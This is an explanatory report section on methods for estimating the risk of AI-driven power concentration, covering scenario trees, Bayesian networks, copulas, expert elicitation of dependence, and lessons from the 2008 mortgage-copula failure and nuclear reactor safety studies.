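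The researchers used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate risk in a world without useful AI. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers, but only for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different imaginary experts. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers, drawing all the inputs for each run from a single expert. This preserves any tendency of one expert to give high figures throughout, which averaging each input separately would lose.

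Expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were too narrow and symmetrical. Human experts also estimated one of the models, and they expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The paper advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

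Another weakness is how the models handle extreme losses. Experts gave a best guess and a range for the damage from a typical successful attack, but a few catastrophic attacks could account for much of the total. The models also leave out defenders who respond by improving their security.

### Limits of networks

The 2026 workshop on AI risk modeling identified several problems that also apply to power concentration. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so treating writing malware and hiding it as independent steps underestimates their joint probability. Most models also describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Since the catastrophes haven't happened, nobody can check the predictions against actual outcomes.

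Like scenario trees, Bayesian networks handle feedback poorly, because their arrows can't form a loop. The estimator can again add time by giving each factor a separate node for each year. Suppose a large lead and fast research are yes-or-no variables over five years, and each depends on both of the previous year's values. The network needs 34 numbers, or only 10 if the same probabilities apply every year, compared with 1,023 for a full scenario tree. Jackson and colleagues agree that adding time this way is feasible but caution that it greatly increases the number of uncertain inputs.

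### How a copula works

A copula describes how strongly variables depend on one another without any claim about causes, as Touzet and colleagues explain. It joins separate marginal probabilities into one joint distribution. Sklar's theorem guarantees that this is always possible. If F is the chance that every variable is at or below a given value, and F₁ to Fₙ are the corresponding chances for each variable alone, there is a copula C such that:

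F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

An estimator can therefore choose the marginals first and the dependence afterwards. The best-known copula is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the normal distribution, or bell curve. For yes-or-no factors, it treats each factor as having a hidden score drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A factor with a 30 percent chance occurs when its score is above 0.524, because 30 percent of the area under the curve lies above that point.

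To make the factors dependent, the estimator makes the scores correlated. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, each score can be written as √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z, where M is the same for all the factors and each factor has its own independent Z. A high M pushes every score up together. Once M is known, the factors are independent, so the chance that all five occur is their individual chance at that value of M, raised to the fifth power. Averaging over all values of M gives:

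P(all five) = ∫ φ(m) × Φ((√ρ × m − 0.524) ÷ √(1 − ρ))⁵ dm

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at m, and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. Numerical integration gives the results below for the example with five marginals of 30 percent.

| Correlation between the hidden scores | Chance of all five factors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 30% |

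A correlation of 0.5 between the scores means one factor's occurrence raises the chance of another from 30 to 52 percent. The correlation between the events is lower, at about 0.32, so the two aren't interchangeable. It is easier to judge the 52 percent directly and then find the correlation that produces it.

The correlation between the scores would have to be about 0.37 to match the 3.5 percent from the scenario tree. Even then, the two models would differ on particular pairs. In the tree, the chance of a fast takeoff given a software explosion is 80 percent, while the chance of secrecy given a large lead is only 43 percent. A copula with one correlation uses the same correlation for every pair. Giving each of the ten pairs its own correlation would fix this, but the estimator would then need 15 numbers, compared with nine for the network.

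### Tail dependence

A distribution's tail is its rare, extreme end. Tail dependence measures whether variables still tend to be extreme together as the extremes become rarer. Formally, it is the limit, as q approaches zero, of the probability that one variable is in its highest q percent given that another is in its own highest q percent.

For the Gaussian copula, this limit is zero unless the correlation is perfect, so even a link that seems strong in ordinary conditions fades in the tail. The t copula uses a distribution that produces more extreme values, and occasionally makes all the scores extreme at once, as a war or a financial panic might. The table compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5, with the t copula set to three degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes common.

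| Chance of each factor | Second factor given the first: Gaussian | Second factor given the first: t | All five: Gaussian | All five: t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 53% | 5.5% | About 6% |
| 1% | 13% | 33% | 0.0075% | About 0.08% |

The choice between a Gaussian and a t copula barely matters when each factor has a 30 percent chance of occurring. When each has a 1 percent chance, all five are about ten times as likely to occur together under the t copula as under the Gaussian. As the factors become rarer still, the chance that one occurs given that another has falls towards zero under the Gaussian copula but levels off at 31 percent under the t copula.

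Stricter definitions can easily move estimates of power concentration into the tail. A factor such as "a large lead" might have a probability of 30 percent, but it becomes much rarer if the definition requires a lead big enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state, or enough armed machines within two years. An estimator who tightened the definitions but kept the same Gaussian copula would unintentionally weaken the links between the factors. That would be a mistake if one event, such as an intelligence explosion, could cause even the most extreme versions of several factors.

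### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks used Gaussian copulas to estimate how many loans in a pool would default together. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) explains why these estimates mattered so much. Banks pooled mortgages and other debts, then sold claims on them in layers. The bottom layer was typically worth about 5 percent of the pool and took the first losses. The next 15 percent took any further losses, and the top 80 percent was safe until a fifth of the pool had defaulted. The top layer could therefore get an AAA rating even if the whole pool deserved only BBB.

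The safety of the top layer depended on borrowers not defaulting at the same time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each mortgage in a very large pool has a 5 percent chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than a fifth of the pool defaults. If defaults are independent, there is almost no chance of such a loss. In a Gaussian copula, the chance is 0.4 percent with a correlation of 0.1 and 4.3 percent with a correlation of 0.3.

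Many of the people who built these models knew that they were flawed. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) draws on interviews with several of them from before the crisis. Even the one who came closest to defending the Gaussian copula accepted that it tended to underestimate how often extreme events occur. The correlation was also supposed to be a property of the whole pool, and so the same for every layer, but modelers had to assume a higher correlation for the top layer than for the middle layers to reproduce market prices. The trade magazine Risk had warned readers about the model's blind spot in October 2001, according to its retrospective *Risk 25*.

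Banks kept using the model largely because everyone else did. It gave traders at different firms a common way to discuss prices. It also affected their pay, because a trader whose model differed too much from the accountants' might not get immediate credit for a deal's expected profit. MacKenzie and Spears found that better alternatives appeared later in the decade, but that only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, adopted the one they describe.

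Donnelly and Embrechts consider the copula too simple for the job, but argue that the misuse of mathematics was only one cause of the crisis. Banks that sold their loans had less reason to check borrowers, so lending standards fell and individual mortgages also became more likely to default.

Someone estimating power concentration has no market prices to check a correlation against, but can judge several conditional probabilities directly and see whether one correlation reproduces them all. In the five-factor example, no single correlation can produce both an 80 percent probability of a fast takeoff given an explosion and a 43 percent probability of secrecy given a large lead.

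### Copulas for AI risk

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using copulas to model processes in which a failure at one stage affects the others. Data on AI failures are scarce, so the paper suggests starting from a "lookalike", such as the failure record of ordinary industrial robots, and adding a small chance of an extreme failure. Modelers would then revise the figures as real data arrived.

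The paper tests the idea on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. AI usually does each stage better than the existing method but occasionally fails badly. A Gaussian copula links the stages, and the simulation adds up their costs or delays.

| Version | Average total | Chance that the total exceeds 30 | Average of the worst 5% |
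|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 17% | 50 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 10.9 | 11% | 45 |
| AI at every stage | 11.8 | 5% | 63 |

Using AI at every stage makes a total above 30 much less likely but makes the worst cases worse. Looking only at the chance of exceeding 30 would miss the second effect.

Perrier also models the business as a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with fixed probabilities. With this method, using AI at every stage raises the average total from 40 to 44 and the chance of a total above 100 from 4 to 11 percent. All the inputs are invented, so neither method's result is evidence about AI. But the average falls under one method and rises under the other, which shows that the choice of model can reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

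The example also leaves out tail dependence. Each AI stage can fail in an extreme way, but a Gaussian copula makes extreme failures at different stages unlikely to coincide. If all three stages ran on the same AI model, a single flaw could make them all fail at once, as a shared flaw could with an army's machines.

### Choosing between a tree, a network and a copula

| Method | What the estimator must supply | What is easy to miss | When to choose it |
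|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario tree | An order of events and a probability for each branch | A common cause that has no branch of its own | A few events happen in a clear sequence |
| Bayesian network | Arrows, and probabilities for each node given its direct causes | The assumption behind each missing arrow | New evidence will keep arriving, or the estimator wants to compare policies |
| Copula | Marginals, correlations and a type of copula | The causes of the dependence, and how it behaves in the tail | The marginals are easier to judge than the causal links |

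For the five-factor example, a tree is enough to calculate the chance that all the factors occur, and a network with the same assumptions gives the same 3.5 percent. The network is worth the extra effort when the estimator wants to update on a new capability report or predict the effect of a disclosure law. A copula is useful earlier, as a quick test of whether dependence matters. It does in the example, where raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the joint probability sixfold. But a copula doesn't specify which factors cause which, so it can't show what would happen if a government prevented one of them.

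An estimator can use more than one method. Participants in the 2026 workshop favored building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might produce different estimates of a risk but show the same safeguard reducing it most. That shared result may matter more to a decision-maker than the exact probability.

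## Eliciting the probabilities and testing the result

Trees, networks and copulas only combine probabilities. For power concentration, people have to supply nearly all of those probabilities from judgment, including those for how one factor affects another.

### Asking about dependence

A simple way to elicit a conditional probability is to ask for a count: "Of 100 worlds in which one company has a large lead, in how many does it also keep its best AI secret?" The estimator then answers the same question for 100 worlds without a large lead. If both answers are 30, the estimator thinks a lead and secrecy are unrelated. If the answers are 43 and 24, as the five-factor example implies, the estimator thinks they are positively correlated.

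Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on such questions in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*. Asking for counts helped people judge single probabilities more easily and accurately, but there is little evidence on whether this also works for dependence. In one experiment, business students judged how closely pairs such as height and weight, or the prices of two stocks, were related. Of six ways of asking, conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied correlations that can't exist. The students did better when they estimated a correlation directly or chose from a seven-point scale from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive".

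This is weak evidence about AI, because the students knew the subject matter well. Nobody has seen a hundred intelligence explosions. But words may be a useful starting point, and safety engineers already have a way to turn them into numbers. A method for studying human error, which Werner and colleagues describe, uses this formula:

P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) ÷ (K + 1)

K is 1 for high dependence, 6 for medium and 19 for low. If B has a 30 percent chance by itself, its chance given A is 65 percent with high dependence, 40 percent with medium and 34 percent with low. Someone who calls a link "high" but puts the conditional probability at 35 percent should reconsider one of the two answers.

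People also confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A), and see links between events that aren't related. Having them fill in a table of every combination of events greatly improved consistency in one study. In the example of a software explosion and a large lead, 18 worlds in 100 have both, 12 have only the explosion, 12 have only the lead and 58 have neither. Every conditional probability for the pair follows from those four numbers.

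This becomes impractical with five factors, which have 32 combinations, and experts grow uneasy as the list of conditions gets longer. It is easier to ask about each factor given only an explosion, then ask separately about any other link that seems important, such as the one between a lead and secrecy.

### Using several experts

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol, in which experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. The discussion can reveal that two people understood a question differently, and separate estimates make it harder for one confident person to decide the result.

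Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organizer already knows. Roger Cooke, who developed a well-known version, says in *Building on Foundations* (2021) that nuclear safety work in the 1990s did the most to establish methods for eliciting dependence. Werner and colleagues report that averaging more people's correlation estimates reduced the error, and that averaging only the best performers reduced it further. But in a study of rainfall, the experts who were best at judging single quantities weren't the best at judging dependence. So a good record of predicting AI milestones isn't enough to show that someone can judge how the five factors are linked.

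Some conditional forecasts about AI already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked for the chance of a catastrophe given rapid or slow AI progress. In work described by Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti and John Halstead start from a hypothetical test result, such as AI enabling an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic. Neither covers the links among the five factors.

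Conditional questions can also show where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. A similar group could discuss power concentration one conditional probability at a time. They might find that they agree about what an explosion would lead to and disagree only about whether one will happen.

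### Checking the numbers

The first check is whether the conditional probabilities reproduce the marginals. Suppose someone puts the chance of a large lead at 30 percent overall, 60 percent with an explosion and 25 percent without one. If the chance of an explosion is 30 percent, the two conditional figures imply 35.5 percent overall, so at least one number has to change. The estimator can catch this only by asking for all four numbers, because calculating one from the other three would hide the inconsistency.

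Next, the estimator checks that every joint probability is within its bounds. If the chance of an explosion is 30 percent and the chance of a lead given an explosion is 60 percent, the chance of both is 18 percent. The overall chance of a lead then can't be 15 percent, because it must be at least as high as the chance of both. The 3.5 percent for all five factors is within its bounds of zero and 30 percent.

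Reversing the order of events is a harder test. The two columns below describe the same invented example, and each probability is conditional on the factors above it.

| Starting with the explosion | | Starting with enforcement | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | 30% | Automated enforcement | 30% |
| Fast takeoff | 80% | Secrecy | 34% |
| Large lead | 60% | Large lead | 47% |
| Secrecy | 60% | Fast takeoff | 72% |
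| Automated enforcement | 40% | Software explosion | 99% |
| All five | 3.5% | All five | 3.5% |

An estimator can answer the questions in the right-hand column without looking at the left. The two totals will rarely match exactly, but a large gap means some of the answers are inconsistent. The 99 percent figure is useful to examine. It follows from the assumption that the other four factors hardly ever coincide without an explosion, so someone who finds it too high has reason to question that assumption.

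Finally, the estimator tests which number affects the total most. Each row of the next table changes one of the five figures in the example's product and keeps the other four fixed. The ranges are also invented, though several use figures from earlier examples.

| Figure changed | Range | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | 25–65% | 2.9–7.5% |
| Fast takeoff given an explosion | 60–95% | 2.6–4.1% |
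| Large lead given an explosion | 30–90% | 1.7–5.2% |
| Secrecy given an explosion | 28–80% | 1.6–4.6% |
| Automated enforcement given an explosion | 8–60% | 0.7–5.2% |

The total is the product of the five figures, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Each figure's contribution to the uncertainty in the total therefore depends on the ratio between the high and low ends of its range. That ratio is largest for automated enforcement, mainly because the low estimate of 8 percent is for having enough armed machines within two years, while the high estimate of 60 percent is for surveillance and censorship. A clearer definition would narrow that range, but more evidence about AI wouldn't narrow it much.

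Changing one figure at a time understates the uncertainty, since several could be wrong together. The total is 0.1 percent with all five figures at the bottom of their ranges and 27 percent with all five at the top. A simulation that varies every input at once, like the one Tadepalli ran for the conditions of an explosion, shows how likely such combinations are. But it requires an assumption about whether the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

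### Errors that forecasters share

Suppose the five factors are independent, and their probabilities are either all 10 percent or all 50 percent. An estimator who thinks the two cases equally likely would give each factor a 30 percent chance. The chance of all five is 0.001 percent in the low case and 3.1 percent in the high case, so the average is 1.6 percent. Multiplying the five 30 percent figures gives only 0.24 percent. This is too low because the five estimates would all be wrong in the same direction, even though the factors do not affect one another.

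There is some evidence that AI forecasters make the same mistakes. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some forecasts have been accurate, however. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. The median was too low on two other tests, by 20 percentage points on one of hacking skill and about 13 points on one of simple computer tasks.

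Forecasters who underestimate AI progress would probably also underestimate the probability of a software explosion and that of a fast takeoff. Their estimates of secrecy might be less affected, because secrecy also depends on disclosure laws. The example in which all five probabilities are 10 percent or all five are 50 percent therefore probably exaggerates the effect of shared error, but ignoring shared error would make the joint estimate too low.

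### Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates examined how uncertainty about the probability of each step affects the product of those probabilities. Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, and argued that averages are misleading here and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

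An invented example shows how this can happen. A catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. If the estimator draws the three probabilities independently, all three are 90 percent in only one draw in eight, and the risk is then 73 percent. Half of the draws give a risk below 1 percent. The average risk is 12.5 percent, but seven draws in eight give a lower one. Most draws give a fairly low risk because one low probability is enough to make the product small.

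The result depends on drawing the probabilities independently. If the same mistake affects all three, so that they are either all 10 percent or all 90 percent, the average rises to 36.5 percent and half of the draws represent very dangerous worlds. The survey behind the essay's main result gives some reason to expect this kind of correlation. Of 42 respondents, three gave a probability below 10 percent at three or more steps, while fewer than one would be expected to do so if the answers were independent. Bates accepted that the answers were somewhat correlated but thought the correlation too weak to change the conclusion. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, the correlation is between opinions rather than events.

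Critics also objected that the essay varied the probabilities but kept the same chain of steps. Counting catastrophes that skip a step would raise the estimated risk. Other structural changes could lower it. Allowing for the alignment problem to be solved before dangerous AI arrives cut one estimate by about a third.

Whether the average is misleading depends on the decision. Someone who must choose safeguards before learning which world they live in should use the average, because it includes the small chance of a very dangerous one. The spread matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for research. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, finding out which kind we live in could be worth a lot.

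### What reactor engineers learned

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with backup systems, because a single fire could disable several at once.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) often had no data on such joint failures. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, explain how it produced estimates anyway. The study calculated a low figure by assuming that the failures were independent and a high figure by assuming that they always happened together. Where it judged the link to be loose, it took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. For five factors at 30 percent each, the result is:

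√(0.243 percent × 30 percent) = 2.7 percent

This is close to the 3.5 percent from the scenario tree only by coincidence. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of the method "boggles the mind". In their example, the method gave a one-in-a-billion chance that three neighboring control rods would all fail. The ordinary average of the two figures, an equally defensible choice, gave about one in a million. In the five-factor example, it gives 15 percent.

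Another problem is that the true lower bound is zero, not the independent figure, and using zero would make the geometric mean zero too. Samanta and Mitra add that the method underestimates more as the individual events get rarer. With five factors at 1 percent each, it gives 0.0001 percent. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives 75 times as much, even though Gaussian copulas are known for understating joint extremes.

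Engineers then turned to models that use failure records. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once. In data on six types of component, this share was between 10 and 20 percent. In the example, those shares would make the chance of all five factors 3.2 to 6.1 percent, but there is no reason to think that the risk factors for power concentration behave like pumps and valves. O’Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, describe a widely used successor that relies on the observed ratio of common-cause failures to independent ones. AI has no comparable database, and Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify most of a reactor's possible failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI.

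The engineers' procedure is more useful here than their numbers. In a 1988 guide for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts first model the system, then look for groups of components that a single cause could disable. The guide uses "common cause failure" only for dependence whose cause isn't already in the model. Similarly, an estimator who has included a software explosion in the tree should not add a general correlation to represent the same link.

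Lewis and colleagues thought the best protection was to list the events that could start several failures, such as fires, floods and human error, and deal with each directly. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems in March 1975, yet the Reactor Safety Study didn't identify fire as an important cause of accidents. A similar list for power concentration might include war, which could justify secrecy, speed up the deployment of armed machines and lead a government to merge its AI projects, even without a software explosion.

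### Reporting the result

Lewis and colleagues preferred a range to a single number when data are poor, provided the range is narrow enough to be useful. For the five-factor example, "between zero and 30 percent" is correct but too wide to be much use. A better report would give a central figure of 3.5 percent, a range of 0.7 to 7.5 percent from changing one input at a time, and a note that the total could fall outside that range if several inputs were wrong together.

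The report should also state which links between factors it assumes. In the example, an explosion makes the other four factors more likely, and they don't otherwise affect one another. Readers who think a large lead encourages secrecy can then see that the estimate leaves out that link, and redo the calculation with it included.

Each important number also needs a stated reason. During the Browns Ferry fire, four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air had run out. The Reactor Safety Study used a formula that treated the timing as random, and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Anyone who knew about the tank could have seen that the formula didn't apply. Similarly, a reader can't judge a 60 percent chance of secrecy without knowing whether it rests on disclosure laws, commercial pressure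 or the number of insiders.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the overall risk of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. Its summary, by far the most widely read part, didn't emphasize the uncertainty enough, and people misused the summary in arguments about whether reactors were safe. An estimator should therefore put the range and the main assumptions next to the central figure wherever it appears.
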